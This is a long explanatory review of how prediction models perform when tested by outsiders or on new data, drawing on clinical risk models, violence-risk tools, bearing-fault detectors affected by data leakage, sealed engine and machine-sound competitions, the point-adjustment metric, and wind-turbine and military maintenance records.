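A buyer may care more about how much accuracy varies between screening programmes than about the average. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) combined 14 studies covering 1.2 million screening examinations and found an average AUROC of 0.890. The 95% prediction interval for a new screening programme ran from 0.731 to 0.960.

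### The models nobody tests

All these figures describe models that somebody chose to test elsewhere. Such tests have become more common. According to *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (2026), the number of papers on clinical prediction models rose from 33 in 2001 to 4,354 in 2025, and the share whose abstracts describe an attempt at external validation rose from 3% to 13.9%. Even that share may be too high, because when the researchers read 90 such papers from 2021 in full, they found that 19% only recommended external validation as future work.

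Tests by outsiders are even rarer. *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population* (2016) found that independent investigators had tested 19% of models. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* (2025) covers 103 models for diabetes in pregnancy, of which 12 had been externally validated, none by independent researchers. Nine of the 12 validations used later patients from the same centre. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) lists 110 models, of which one was tested on outside patients. That model scored 0.590 in one group and 0.523 in another.

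The untested models may well be worse than the tested ones. In the Tufts registry, developers built the untested models on a median of 1,227 patients, compared with 2,130 for the tested ones. Models built on smaller samples are more likely to fit chance patterns.

### Developers against outsiders

The data and the tester usually change together, but some studies allow a rough comparison between testers. Siontis and colleagues found a median loss of 0.04 when the testers included an original author and 0.05 when they did not. On these figures, most of the loss appears even when developers test their own models, and the loss is about 0.01 larger when outsiders test them. But the two groups contain different models, and both groups are small.

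Scores can also fall when the same team runs both tests. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers trained several types of model on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on others. Every type scored well on the collection it was trained on and poorly on the others. How far scores fell depended more on which collections were used for training and testing than on the type of model. The models usually kept their sensitivity but lost specificity. AUROC fell much less than measures that depend on how many positive predictions are correct.

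Wessler and colleagues had enough tests to try to isolate the effect of who does the testing statistically. They compared tests published in the same paper as the model with tests by outsiders in later papers. The developers' results were better by 9.8 percentage points of the model's original margin over chance. For a typical model with an original AUROC of 0.77, that is a difference of about 0.026.

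Developers may have chosen more similar patients, so the team adjusted for similarity and other study features. This shrank the advantage to 5.5 points, or about 0.015 of AUROC, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 11.9. In the same analysis, testing on distantly related patients lowered scores by 9.8 points. The patients therefore seem to matter more than the tester, but the interval is consistent with a tester effect anywhere from zero to more than 0.03 of AUROC.

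### Violence-risk tools

The strongest evidence that results depend on who does the testing comes from psychiatry and criminal justice. Psychiatrists and prison staff use standard questionnaires and checklists to judge whether someone is likely to be violent. The designers of these tools may earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) combined 83 studies of nine such tools, covering 30,165 people, to examine whether designers got better results than other researchers.

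Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio: the odds that the tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A tool no better than chance scores 1. Designers' studies averaged 6.22 and independent studies 3.08. Accuracy differs by much less than the twofold gap in odds ratios. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both are about 71% at an odds ratio of 6.22 and about 64% at 3.08. If the odds ratio is the same at every threshold, the AUROCs are roughly 0.77 and 0.68. That difference of 0.09 is still far larger than anything Siontis or Wessler and colleagues found.

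There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Only 12 of the 104 groups of people came from designers' studies. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for type of offence, age and ethnicity, the estimated effect did not shrink, but it became too uncertain to be statistically significant (p = 0.08). The main analysis counted people at moderate or high risk as flagged, and when the team counted only those at high risk, they no longer found clear evidence of an effect.

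The designers and the outsiders also tested different tools. About 40% of the independent groups involved three tools that no designer's study covered. The most common of these was the Psychopathy Checklist, whose designer meant it to measure personality. Tools that leave the final rating to a clinician's judgement were used in half of the designers' groups but only 28% of the independent ones, and these tools did better whoever tested them. Designers still got better results within each kind of tool, though neither difference was statistically significant.

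Singh and colleagues suggest several explanations. Designers may leave poor results unpublished, or test their tools on the kinds of people the tools were designed for. They may also train raters better and follow the manual more closely. In that case, the designers' score would be a fair estimate for a well-run clinic, and the independent score would be a better guide to ordinary use.

Earlier reviews disagreed about whether tools score better when their designers test them, partly in line with the reviewers' own interests. Blair and colleagues found a designer advantage in 2008. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had co-written two of the three tools in that review, reanalysed the evidence on those two and found no advantage. Guy also found none, in a master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools. Singh and colleagues criticise the two reviews that found no advantage for relying on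 AUROC and lacking proper significance tests. In Singh and colleagues' review, 25 studies had a designer or translator among the authors, and none disclosed the conflict of interest.

To score someone with one of these tools, a rater has to read a file or interview the person, so the tester may have more influence than with a formula that takes its inputs from a database. This could explain why the effect looks larger here than in cardiology, but nobody has tested this directly.

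Commercial image-reading software shows little sign of such an effect. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* compares four industry-funded studies with 11 that had no industry funding. The funded studies had higher sensitivity (94% against 89%) but lower specificity (86% against 90%). This looks more like the result of a lower threshold for flagging fractures than of a more flattering test.

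### The dispute over software defects

Programmers use defect prediction models to guess which parts of a program contain bugs, based on measurements such as the length and complexity of the code. In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) combined 600 results from 42 studies of these models. Differences between research groups accounted for 31% of the variation in the models' performance, while differences between types of algorithm accounted for 1.3%.

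Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues replied in 2016 that the effect of the research group was hard to separate from the effects of other choices, because groups tend to reuse the same datasets and code measurements. If one group always works on an easy dataset that nobody else uses, no statistical analysis can tell whether its high scores come from the group or the dataset. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues reduced this overlap, the choice of code measurements mattered more than the group. Shepperd and colleagues answered that the reanalysis used only about a fifth of their data, and that in a larger subset the group still mattered more than the algorithm.

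The critics are right that the 31% cannot be read as bias. Even if it could, we would learn little from it about developers in particular, because it measures how much groups differ from one another, including groups that scored unusually low.

### How to separate the two effects

A study could separate the effects by having the developer and an outsider each test the same unchanged model on both the developer's data and a new hospital's data. Suppose that they got these AUROCs:

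| | Developer's data | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| **Outsider tests** | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The developer's home score and the outsider's score at the new hospital differ by 0.06. Changing the data accounts for 0.05 of this gap and changing the tester for 0.01.

Both testers would have to start from the raw records, because the exclusions, outcome definitions and thresholds are already decided in a finished file. Each should make these choices without seeing the other's results, and a third person should publish all four scores.

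Testing one model would not settle whether it matters in general who tests, and the number of hospitals needed depends heavily on the study design. Suppose the true tester effect is 0.015, as in Wessler and colleagues' adjusted estimate, and AUROC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. If developers and outsiders tested at different hospitals, each side would need about 175 hospitals for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If both tested at the same hospitals, and the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.02, about 15 hospitals would be enough.

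## Do bearing-fault detectors work on bearings they have not seen?

When a medical model is evaluated independently, the tester and the data usually both change. Engineers studying machine parts can keep the tester, and even the trained model, the same and change only the test recordings. When one team did this with bearings, some scores fell by much more than the 0.05 drop in AUROC typical of medical models.

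### How a fault shows in vibration

A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn with little friction. It has an inner ring fixed to the shaft, an outer ring fixed to the machine, balls or rollers between the rings, and a cage that keeps them apart. Damage often starts as a small pit in a ring or a ball. Each time a ball rolls over the pit, it jolts the machine slightly, and a vibration sensor on the casing picks this up.

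The rhythm of the knocks depends on where the pit is. In a bearing with nine balls, the shaft might turn 30 times a second while the ring of balls travels round 12 times a second. A pit in the stationary outer ring then produces 9 × 12 = 108 knocks a second. The inner ring turns with the shaft, 18 turns a second faster than the balls, so a pit there produces 9 × 18 = 162. Engineers can look for these rhythms in the signal's envelope, the rise and fall in the strength of the vibration. Many researchers instead train a neural network on the raw signal without specifying which patterns it should use.

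A neural network needs many training examples, but a test rig yields few recordings, so researchers cut each recording into short segments. A ten-second recording from a sensor that takes 12,000 readings a second contains 120,000 readings. Cutting it into segments of 2,048 readings, about a sixth of a second each, gives 58 examples, or 231 if each segment overlaps the next by three quarters. But all 231 come from one bearing, so they contain much less information than segments from 231 different bearings would.

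### The Case Western recordings

The most widely used recordings come from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. According to *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024), the experimenters used electric sparks to cut defects 7 to 28 thousandths of an inch wide (0.18 to 0.71 mm) into inner rings, outer rings and balls. They ran the damaged bearings at either end of an electric motor, under four loads from zero to three horsepower, and recorded about ten seconds each time. They had a single pair of healthy bearings for comparison.

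*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of how researchers test on these data. It uses a part of the collection with 18 damaged bearings and two healthy ones. It also reviews 18 papers from 2025 on fault detectors trained on this or similar collections. All 18 papers reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%.

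### Three ways to divide the data

Before training, a researcher has to decide which segments to hold out for the test. Dividing by segment means picking them at random from all the segments, so the test contains pieces of the same recordings as the training data. Dividing by operating condition means holding out all recordings made under certain conditions, such as a load of three horsepower. Dividing by bearing means holding out all recordings of certain bearings, whatever the load.

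Division by condition is less strict than it sounds. The model has not seen the test load, but the Case Western experimenters ran the same damaged bearings at every load, so each bearing in the test has already appeared in training, labelled with the correct answer. The loads also make little difference to the motor, whose speed falls only from 1,797 to 1,730 turns a minute.

Suppose, for example, that every bearing has its own faint hum, caused by small differences in manufacture and fitting, and that the hum rises slightly with load. A detector could ignore damage altogether and label each new recording by finding the training recording with the closest hum and copying its label.

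| Bearing | True state | Hum in training, low load | Hum in the test, high load | Closest match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Healthy | 310 Hz | 313 Hz | A | Healthy (right) |
| B | Damaged | 340 Hz | 343 Hz | B | Damaged (right) |
| C | Healthy | 370 Hz | 373 Hz | C | Healthy (right) |
| D | Damaged | 400 Hz | 403 Hz | D | Damaged (right) |
| E | Healthy | Not in training | 345 Hz | B | Damaged (wrong) |
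| F | Damaged | Not in training | 366 Hz | C | Healthy (wrong) |

The detector scores 100% on the four bearings used in training, even at a load absent from the training data, but it would be right about half the time on a large number of new bearings. Splitting the data into training and test sets by segment makes the task even easier, because the hums in the test set match those in training almost exactly.

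Vieira and colleagues simulated a version of this with 48 bearings, half of them damaged. Each example had three measurements that reflected damage and 48 that each identified one bearing. Each damage measurement had a mean of 1.5 for damaged bearings and 0 for healthy ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The best possible rule averages the three damage measurements and raises an alarm above 0.75. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or 0.58, so the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations from either mean and the rule is right 90.3% of the time.

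When tested on bearings from the training data, logistic regression scored higher than it could have without recognising individual bearings. A small decision tree, which could check at most three measurements in a row, scored lower on the same test. But the tree did better on new bearings if the training data had included at least four bearings. In that case, a developer who trusted the first test would have picked the model that did worse on new bearings.

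Dividing the recordings by load lets a detector benefit from recognising individual bearings, which would not normally help in a factory. A factory sensor does watch the same bearing for years while the load varies, but that bearing starts out healthy, and a detector that had memorised it as healthy might still classify it as healthy after it was damaged. To benefit from recognising the bearing, the detector would need earlier recordings of it with the same fault, and maintenance staff would normally have replaced it by then.

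### How common the weaker divisions are

Vieira and colleagues cite earlier surveys of studies published between 2008 and 2020. Of 41 studies that used the Case Western recordings, 40 were open to this bias. In a master's dissertation, Loca (2020) also concluded that most work on these recordings divides them in a way that makes the task easy. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (2024) calls the problem "fairly widespread".

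The problem persisted in 2025. Of the 18 papers from that year, eight split their data at random, nine split it by condition, and one did not explain its method. None reported splitting by bearing. The team picked ten of the papers at random from the suitable ones in a single journal and gathered the other eight elsewhere, so the 18 are not a random sample of the field, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

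*Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, a thesis from McMaster University in Canada, makes more cautious claims about a different collection, from Paderborn University in Germany. Of 55 earlier papers that used the collection, the thesis lists ten as likely to be affected by data leakage and only six as dealing with the problem properly. Vieira and colleagues put the share of papers with data-splitting problems above 90%, citing what appears to be the same survey. They seem to count the remaining 39 papers as faulty, which the thesis does not.

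### What happens to the scores

In *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022) trained commonly cited neural networks on the Case Western data, split either by load or by defect size. Splitting by size also keeps the damaged bearings in training and test separate, because the experimenters used a different bearing for each size. The networks chose among seven answers: healthy, or one of three fault types at either end of the motor. According to Rosa and colleagues, accuracy was 95% when the data were split by load and 53% when they were split by size. Even 53% may be too high, because recordings of the only healthy pair of bearings appeared in both training and test.

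*A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (2023), by Abburi and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte, found a smaller drop. One simple classifier's score fell from 85.8% to 69.5%. The McMaster thesis tested six common methods on recordings from McMaster and Paderborn, dividing the data in three ways, and accuracy dropped by more than 40% depending on the division.

A stricter split usually changes the training data as well as the test data, so some of the drop in scores may come from poorer training rather than a fairer test. Hendriks and colleagues split the data by defect size, which left their networks only one size to learn from. Abburi and colleagues trained on faults at one end of the motor and tested on faults at the other.

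Vieira and colleagues removed this doubt by training each model once and changing only the test recordings. Besides Case Western, they used two collections with more healthy bearings. The Paderborn bearings they chose were either healthy or worn out in accelerated lifetime tests, and Paderborn had recorded each one 20 times under each of four operating conditions. The University of Ottawa had recorded each of 20 bearings while it was healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, all at one speed and load. These are the AUROCs for a network that received the raw signal, averaged over the types of fault:

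| What the test contained | Case Western | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Training bearings in another condition | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Training bearings in the same condition, but another recording | – | 0.99 | – |
| The unused last part of the training recordings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The same Paderborn network, then, scores 0.99 on one test and little better than a coin flip on another.

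Each network in the Case Western test learned from just three recordings, one for each type of fault. The new bearings also had defects of a different size, which may explain some of the fall from 1.00 to 0.63. But the team also examined the 15 internal signals that most influenced each classification in one of these networks. Those signals were nearly the same for a given bearing at all four loads and often inconsistent between bearings with the same fault, as one would expect if the network had mostly learned to tell bearings apart.

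In the Ottawa data, the "other condition" was worse damage in a bearing the model had already seen in training, and scores were only slightly higher than on new bearings. The team had replaced only the badly damaged part of the test set, so much of the test still came from new bearings. Recognising an Ottawa bearing is also less useful because each one appears both healthy and damaged, so its identity reveals the type of fault but not whether the fault has developed yet.

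### How well the better detectors do

The team did not tune the models in that experiment. In a separate one, they tuned several kinds of model and tested them on new bearings under 100 different divisions of each collection. The best average AUROC was 0.93 for Ottawa, 0.85 for Case Western, 0.80 for Paderborn and 0.81 for a fourth collection, from Hanoi. So detectors can find faults in new bearings on the same rig, but the scores are well below those in the literature.

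A maintenance manager would notice the difference mainly as false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of faults, the best Ottawa model raised false alarms on 7% to 9% of the other segments for faults in the inner ring, outer ring and balls, but on 46% for cage faults. The Case Western model did so on 27% to 42%, and the Paderborn model on 24% for the inner ring and 60% for the outer. (These include cases where the bearing was damaged but the model named the wrong part.)

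The score also depended heavily on which bearings were in the test set. For the best Paderborn model, the standard deviation across splits was 0.13. A developer who correctly split the data by bearing, but only once, could easily have reported 0.67 or 0.93.

The best model on Case Western and Hanoi was a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees. The team gave it standard measures of the vibration, including the strength of the knocks at each expected rhythm. On Case Western it scored 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best neural network. Vieira and colleagues suspect that leaky tests have helped to make deep learning popular in this field, since large networks are good at memorising. This is plausible, and their simulation supports it, but they have not tested it on the published models.

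The researchers who created the Paderborn collection, however, reported 98.3% accuracy while apparently testing on bearings not used in training, and at least two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues followed the published instructions but could not reproduce these results, and they do not know why.

### More bearings or more recordings?

Vieira and colleagues also varied the number of bearings in the training data. With the Ottawa collection, they trained models on one, two, three or four bearings for each type of fault. Fewer bearings meant fewer recordings, so they repeated the smaller sets more times to keep the amount of training equal. For example, they used 24 recordings 900 times and 36 recordings 600 times, which is 21,600 examples in both cases. The average AUROC still rose with the number of bearings. It also rose in the other three collections, although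 only two settings were possible with Case Western.

The team calls the number of training bearings decisive. Their results support this within the range they tested, but no collection had more than a handful of bearings for each fault, so the results don't show how many would be enough. Extra recordings of the same bearings are clearly a poor substitute for more bearings. The Paderborn models were trained on 880 recordings and the Ottawa models on 36, yet the Ottawa models did better on new bearings. That comparison is rough, because Paderborn's bearings came from several manufacturers and had worn out naturally, which probably makes their faults harder to learn.

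### Other things that can change

A detector may face a new bearing or other changes after training. *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) sets up six tests, each with a different change between training and test. It uses macro-F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. For each possible diagnosis, twice the number of correct identifications is divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. Macro-F1 is the average of these results, and a perfect score is 1.

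| What changed | Collection | Best simpler method | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Case Western | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Defect size | Case Western | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Recording set-up | Case Western | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Operating condition | Paderborn | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Natural damage instead of artificial | Paderborn | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Bearing | Paderborn | 0.36 | 0.33 |

"Leakage-safe" in the title means only that the team never split a recording between training and test, so the same bearing could still appear in both. The load test divides the data by condition, as described above, so its perfect score does not contradict the other studies.

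The Paderborn test with a new operating condition also used bearings from the training data, but the scores were only about 0.5. The shaft turned at 900 revolutions a minute in that test, against 1,500 in training, a much larger change than any in the Case Western data. Bearings evidently become harder to recognise when the conditions differ enough. A developer who splits the data by operating condition can therefore get a very high score or a poor one, depending on how different the conditions are.

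The scores for new bearings are close to what guessing among four answers would give. But the test held out just four bearings, one for each answer, so a single unusual bearing could change the score a lot. Vieira and colleagues left out bearings with damage to both rings, one of the four types, because Paderborn has only three such bearings.

### What this means for products on sale

These are mostly academic developers' tests, rerun by other academics under stricter rules. A few of the researchers work in business, including the Deloitte team and one of Rosa's co-authors, at the monitoring company Dynamox. But the researchers trained their own versions of published methods on public recordings, and none tested a product that a factory can buy.

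When the Case Western recordings are split into training and test data by segment or load, the same bearings can appear in both. A score near 100% on such a split is therefore almost no evidence that a detector will find a fault in a new bearing, which is the main thing a buyer needs to know. If a supplier advertises such a score, the buyer can ask how many different bearings were in the training data and whether any of them were also in the test data.

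Commercial detectors could do better than the academic models, since a supplier may have recordings from thousands of bearings, search directly for the known rhythms of faults, or compare each bearing with its own past. They could also do worse, because even the "new" bearings in most of these tests ran on the same rig, with the same motor and sensors, as the training bearings.

Vieira and colleagues recommend splitting the training and test data to match the detector's intended use. Factories often record where a sensor is but not which bearing it monitors, so a developer may have to hold out sensors instead of bearings. Because a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, holding out whole groups of nearby sensors is safer. If the detector is meant for machines it has never monitored, the developer should hold out entire machines.

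## How do failure predictors do in sealed competitions and working plants?

The researchers who tested the bearing detectors could see the correct answers. In a sealed competition, the organisers publish sensor data, withhold the answers, and score the predictions that teams send in, so a team can't drop awkward cases, or try 30 settings on the final test and report the best one. Tests in working plants are more realistic but messier, because nobody may ever learn whether an alarm was right.

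### The 2008 engine challenge

NASA researchers used the agency's jet engine simulator, C-MAPSS, to produce sensor records of engines wearing out. In 2008 a conference on prognostics and health management (PHM) ran a competition on these data. Teams received records of 218 engines that ran until they failed. For other engines the records stopped before failure, and the teams had to predict how many more operating cycles (roughly, flights) each would last.

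The competition had two sealed tests. On a set of 218 engines, teams could submit predictions once a day and see their score, so they could learn which changes to their models helped. On the final set of 435 engines, each team could submit only once.

The scoring rule penalized late predictions more than early ones because a late warning is more dangerous. *CruiseBench* (2026), a newer engine benchmark that uses the same rule, gives the penalty as e^(*d*/10) − 1 points for a prediction *d* cycles too late and e^(*d*/13) − 1 for one *d* cycles too early. The points for all engines are added up, and the lowest total wins. An error of 20 cycles adds 6.4 points if late and 3.7 if early, but a prediction 50 cycles late adds 147, so a few large errors can decide the ranking.

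*Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) gives detailed results for the top ten entries on each test.

| | Daily test | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Engines | 218 | 435 |
| Average error of the top entry, in cycles | 8.7 | 16.2 |
| Average error across the top ten, in cycles | 12.8 | 19.8 |
| Penalty points per engine for the top entry | 2.3 | 13.0 |

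The top entry's error nearly doubled, but repeated tries on the daily test can't explain all of the increase. The organisers had deliberately changed the spread of remaining lifetimes in the final set to catch models that fitted the daily test too closely and teams that capped their predictions to avoid the heavy penalty for predicting failure too late. The two top tens may also contain different teams. The figures therefore show how much accuracy the leaders lost under new conditions with only one try, but they don't separate the effect of repeated tries from that of the changed lifetimes.

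The choice of measure affected the ranking here too. The runner-up on the final test had a smaller average error than the winner (15.4 cycles against 16.2) but lost on the lopsided score.

NASA kept the final test open after the competition, still with one try per entrant, but hardly anyone used it. Ramasso and Saxena found 40 papers that used the C-MAPSS data. Four reported results on the final set, and three of those were by the competition's prizewinners. The most popular dataset, used in 22 papers, was the simplest one, and NASA had published the answers for it.

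A later NASA test had a similar reception. *Aircraft Engine Gas Path Diagnostic Methods* (Simon, Borguet and colleagues, 2013) describes a set of about 10,000 simulated engines, some healthy and some with one of 18 types of fault. NASA withheld the answers and asked entrants to raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 flights, so that nobody could catch more faults just by setting a low alarm threshold. The software had 16 downloads, and researchers presented results for four methods, including at least one of NASA's own, at the workshop that followed.

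### Listening to unfamiliar machines

A much larger sealed test takes place every year at DCASE, a competition in the automatic recognition of sounds. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, in which teams build systems that detect faulty machines from recordings. The systems learn only from the sounds of healthy machines, because a factory may have no recordings of the faults it wants to catch. Teams develop their systems on seven types of machine, with labelled test clips to check their progress. The organisers then release 1,000 healthy clips and 200 unlabelled test clips for each of several new types of machine, such as a sander and a sewing machine. Teams cannot tune their systems on faults in the new machines, because only the organisers know which clips contain them.

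The organisers publish scores on both the development machines and the new ones. When the AUROCs that DCASE (2025) lists for each machine are averaged, 30 of 35 teams did worse on the new machines, with a median loss of 0.06. In DCASE (2026), 48 of 52 teams did worse, with a median loss of 0.07. These losses are close to the 0.05 typical of medical models in outside tests.

| System | Development machines | New machines |
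|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, 2025 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Winner, 2025 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Team with the highest development score, 2025 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Organisers' baseline, 2026 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Winner, 2026 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| A team with a high development score, 2026 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The new machines do not seem to have been harder in themselves, because the organisers' simple baseline system did about as well on them as on the old ones. Most of the loss probably arose because teams had fitted their systems to the development machines, whose labelled test clips they could consult as often as they liked. The true loss may be larger, since the tables include only the entry from each team that did best on the sealed test. (The development scores look like the teams' own figures, and a few contain obvious typing errors.)

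In 2025 the development scores were misleading about which teams would do best. The team with the highest development score finished last, with a system that did no better than chance, and the team with the second highest finished fourth from last. Neither winner's score fell on the new machines.

Teams also had to choose alarm thresholds without any examples of faults, which is hard, and DCASE publishes the results. In 2025 the listed baseline and nine of the 35 teams flagged every clip from every new machine as faulty, while one team flagged none. A detector that always raises the alarm is useless to a plant, even if its AUROC is high. However, thresholds do not count towards the official ranking, so some teams may not have tried very hard to set them well.

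The sealed test does not closely reproduce factory conditions. The organisers recorded the machines in a laboratory and played factory noise through loudspeakers. Half the test clips record faulty machines, a far higher share than a plant would produce. *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) points out that in the standard set-up the clips are already sorted by machine. That is realistic for a microphone fixed to one pump, but less so for one that picks up a whole factory hall.

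### Point adjustment

Many detectors monitor a continuous stream of readings from a spacecraft, a server or a water plant and classify each time step as normal or faulty. Researchers usually grade them by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. For years, most researchers first applied a correction called point adjustment, which counts every step of a fault as detected if the detector flags at least one of them.

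*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of such measures, gives the original argument that a single alarm is enough to make an operator look, and the operator can then find the rest of the fault. This reasoning is sensible, but an alarm can easily fall within a long fault by chance.

Suppose a sensor record has 10,000 time steps and contains five faults of 100 steps each. A detector that raises alarms at random on 2% of steps flags, on average, 10 of the 500 faulty steps and 190 of the 9,500 normal ones. The chance that it misses all 100 steps of a given fault is 0.98^100, or 13%, so it has an 87% chance of flagging each fault at least once. Point adjustment counts every step of a fault as detected if any one of them is flagged, so on average the detector gets credit for about 434 faulty steps instead of 10.

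| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps counted as detected | 10 of 500 | 434 of 500 |
| False alarms | 190 | 190 |
| Sensitivity | 2% | 87% |
| Positive predictive value | 5% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

The adjustment multiplies the number of correct alarms by 43 and leaves the number of false alarms unchanged. Scores are inflated on real benchmarks too. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), earlier researchers found that random scores beat the best published methods on most datasets with point adjustment, and came last without it. A published F1 of 0.9 with point adjustment is therefore not evidence that a detector works.

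One of several replacements gives credit for a whole fault only if the detector flags at least a set share of its steps. If that share is 20%, the random detector will almost never qualify, because it flags about two steps per fault, and its F1 drops back to 0.03. For cases where one warning per fault is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends a composite score that combines the share of faults detected (87% in the example) with the ordinary positive predictive value (5%). The random detector scores 0.09 on this measure.

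Most of the evidence that the replacement measures work came from the people who proposed them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the measures independently by comparing no-skill detectors with the best of six real ones on 250 sensor records. A measure failed on a record if it gave a no-skill detector at least 90% of the best real detector's score. When the no-skill detectors had a single try, the replacement measures failed on at most 11% of records, so their inventors were right on this point.

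The result changed when Lyu let the no-skill detectors try repeatedly and kept only the best attempt. With 41 tries, a measure that gives credit for alarms near a fault gave misleadingly high scores on 98% of records, and AUROC did so on 60%. Each record has only one fault, usually a short one, so a random detector's AUROC varies widely between tries, and the best of them is likely to look good. Measures based on positive predictive value were much more reliable, and most were misleading on no more than about 14% of records. When only one step in 300 is faulty, almost all random alarms are false, so even a lucky try raises these scores little. Lyu recommends these measures and asks researchers to report a single run or state how many they made.

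### Wind turbines in service

Data from machines in real use are scarce. Ramasso and Saxena note that operators often lack the right sensors or treat their records as confidential, and that few records follow a fault to failure. Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich (2024) complain in *CARE to Compare* that most wind power studies rely on data nobody else can see, and that many publications highlight a couple of successful detections. A couple of successes don't show how many faults a detector missed.

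Gück and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, published operating data from 36 turbines at one onshore wind farm in Portugal and two offshore ones in Germany. The data cover 89 years of turbine operation, split into 95 pieces. Each piece has a year of data for training and between 4 and 98 days for testing. The test period leads up to a fault in 44 of the pieces, and the turbine runs normally in the other 51.

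The normal periods matter because F1 cannot measure performance on them. If a turbine has no fault, a detector cannot raise a correct alarm, so its F1 is zero whether it raises one false alarm or a thousand. The team's own score, CARE, combines how well the detector covers the faults, how accurately it recognises normal operation, how few false alarms it raises, and how early it warns.

This collection is a much better basis for comparison than the private datasets, but it isn't a sealed test, because the labels are public and developers can tune their detectors on them. Faults are also far more common in it than on a real wind farm, which inflates positive predictive value.

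Two earlier competitions on turbine data, "Hack the Wind" and WeDoWind, instead graded detectors by the maintenance costs and savings that their alarms would have produced. This can lead to different conclusions from an accuracy score. Suppose that an inspection costs €5,000 and catching a fault early saves €100,000. Alarms then break even if one in 20 is right, so a detector with a positive predictive value of 15% would save money overall. The same detector would lose money if catching a fault early saved only €20,000.

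### Why plant records are hard to score

Failures are rare, so estimates are rough even when everyone agrees on what happened. If a plant has five failures in a year and the predictor catches four, the predictor's measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to more than 99%. Even with all 44 turbine faults, a detector that caught 35 could have a true sensitivity from about 65% to 89%.

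It is also unclear when a failure begins. The log for the Portuguese wind farm records only when each fault occurred, so Gück and colleagues had to estimate from the sensor data when each one began to develop. For the German farms they had service reports and the operator's help, but they still think some faults may have begun earlier than their labels indicate. If a detector flagged such a fault before its labeled start, the warning would count as a false alarm.

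The hardest problem, familiar from medical models, is that acting on a correct prediction can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose 100 machines in a company's plants are about to fail. A predictor flags 90 of them, along with 30 healthy ones. Crews service all the flagged machines but reach ten of the failing ones too late. Those ten break down, and so do the ten that the predictor missed.

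| | True figure | Figure from the breakdown log |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, or impending failures | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged beforehand | 90 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% (90 of 120) | 8% (10 of 120) |

An analyst who trusts the log will conclude that the predictor is poor, and the faster the crews work, the worse it will look. A supplier may, by mistake or on purpose, do the opposite and count every service after an alarm as a prevented breakdown, which makes all 120 alarms correct. For the same year of operation, the log therefore gives a positive predictive value of 8% and the supplier's count gives 100%, when the true value is 75%.

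Examining the parts they remove can help engineers judge whether an alarm was right, although a cracked gear might have run for another year. Engineers can also hide the predictor's alarms from the crews until the outcome is known, but only where a breakdown would be cheap and harmless. For dangerous machinery, it is better to assign some machines at random to maintenance guided by the predictor and the rest to the usual schedule, then compare total breakdowns and costs. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular alarm was right.

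### The American armed forces

The US Department of Defense spends about $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems, and it first told the armed services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the services had made limited progress until recently and still did not regularly replace parts based on predictions.

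The services reported many successes. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Army estimated that it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years, and the Navy and Marine Corps estimated that replacing faulty helicopter parts early had avoided 29 emergency landings. Each of these figures depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Army officials told GAO that they were confident of the benefits but lacked the measures and historical data to show cause and effect.

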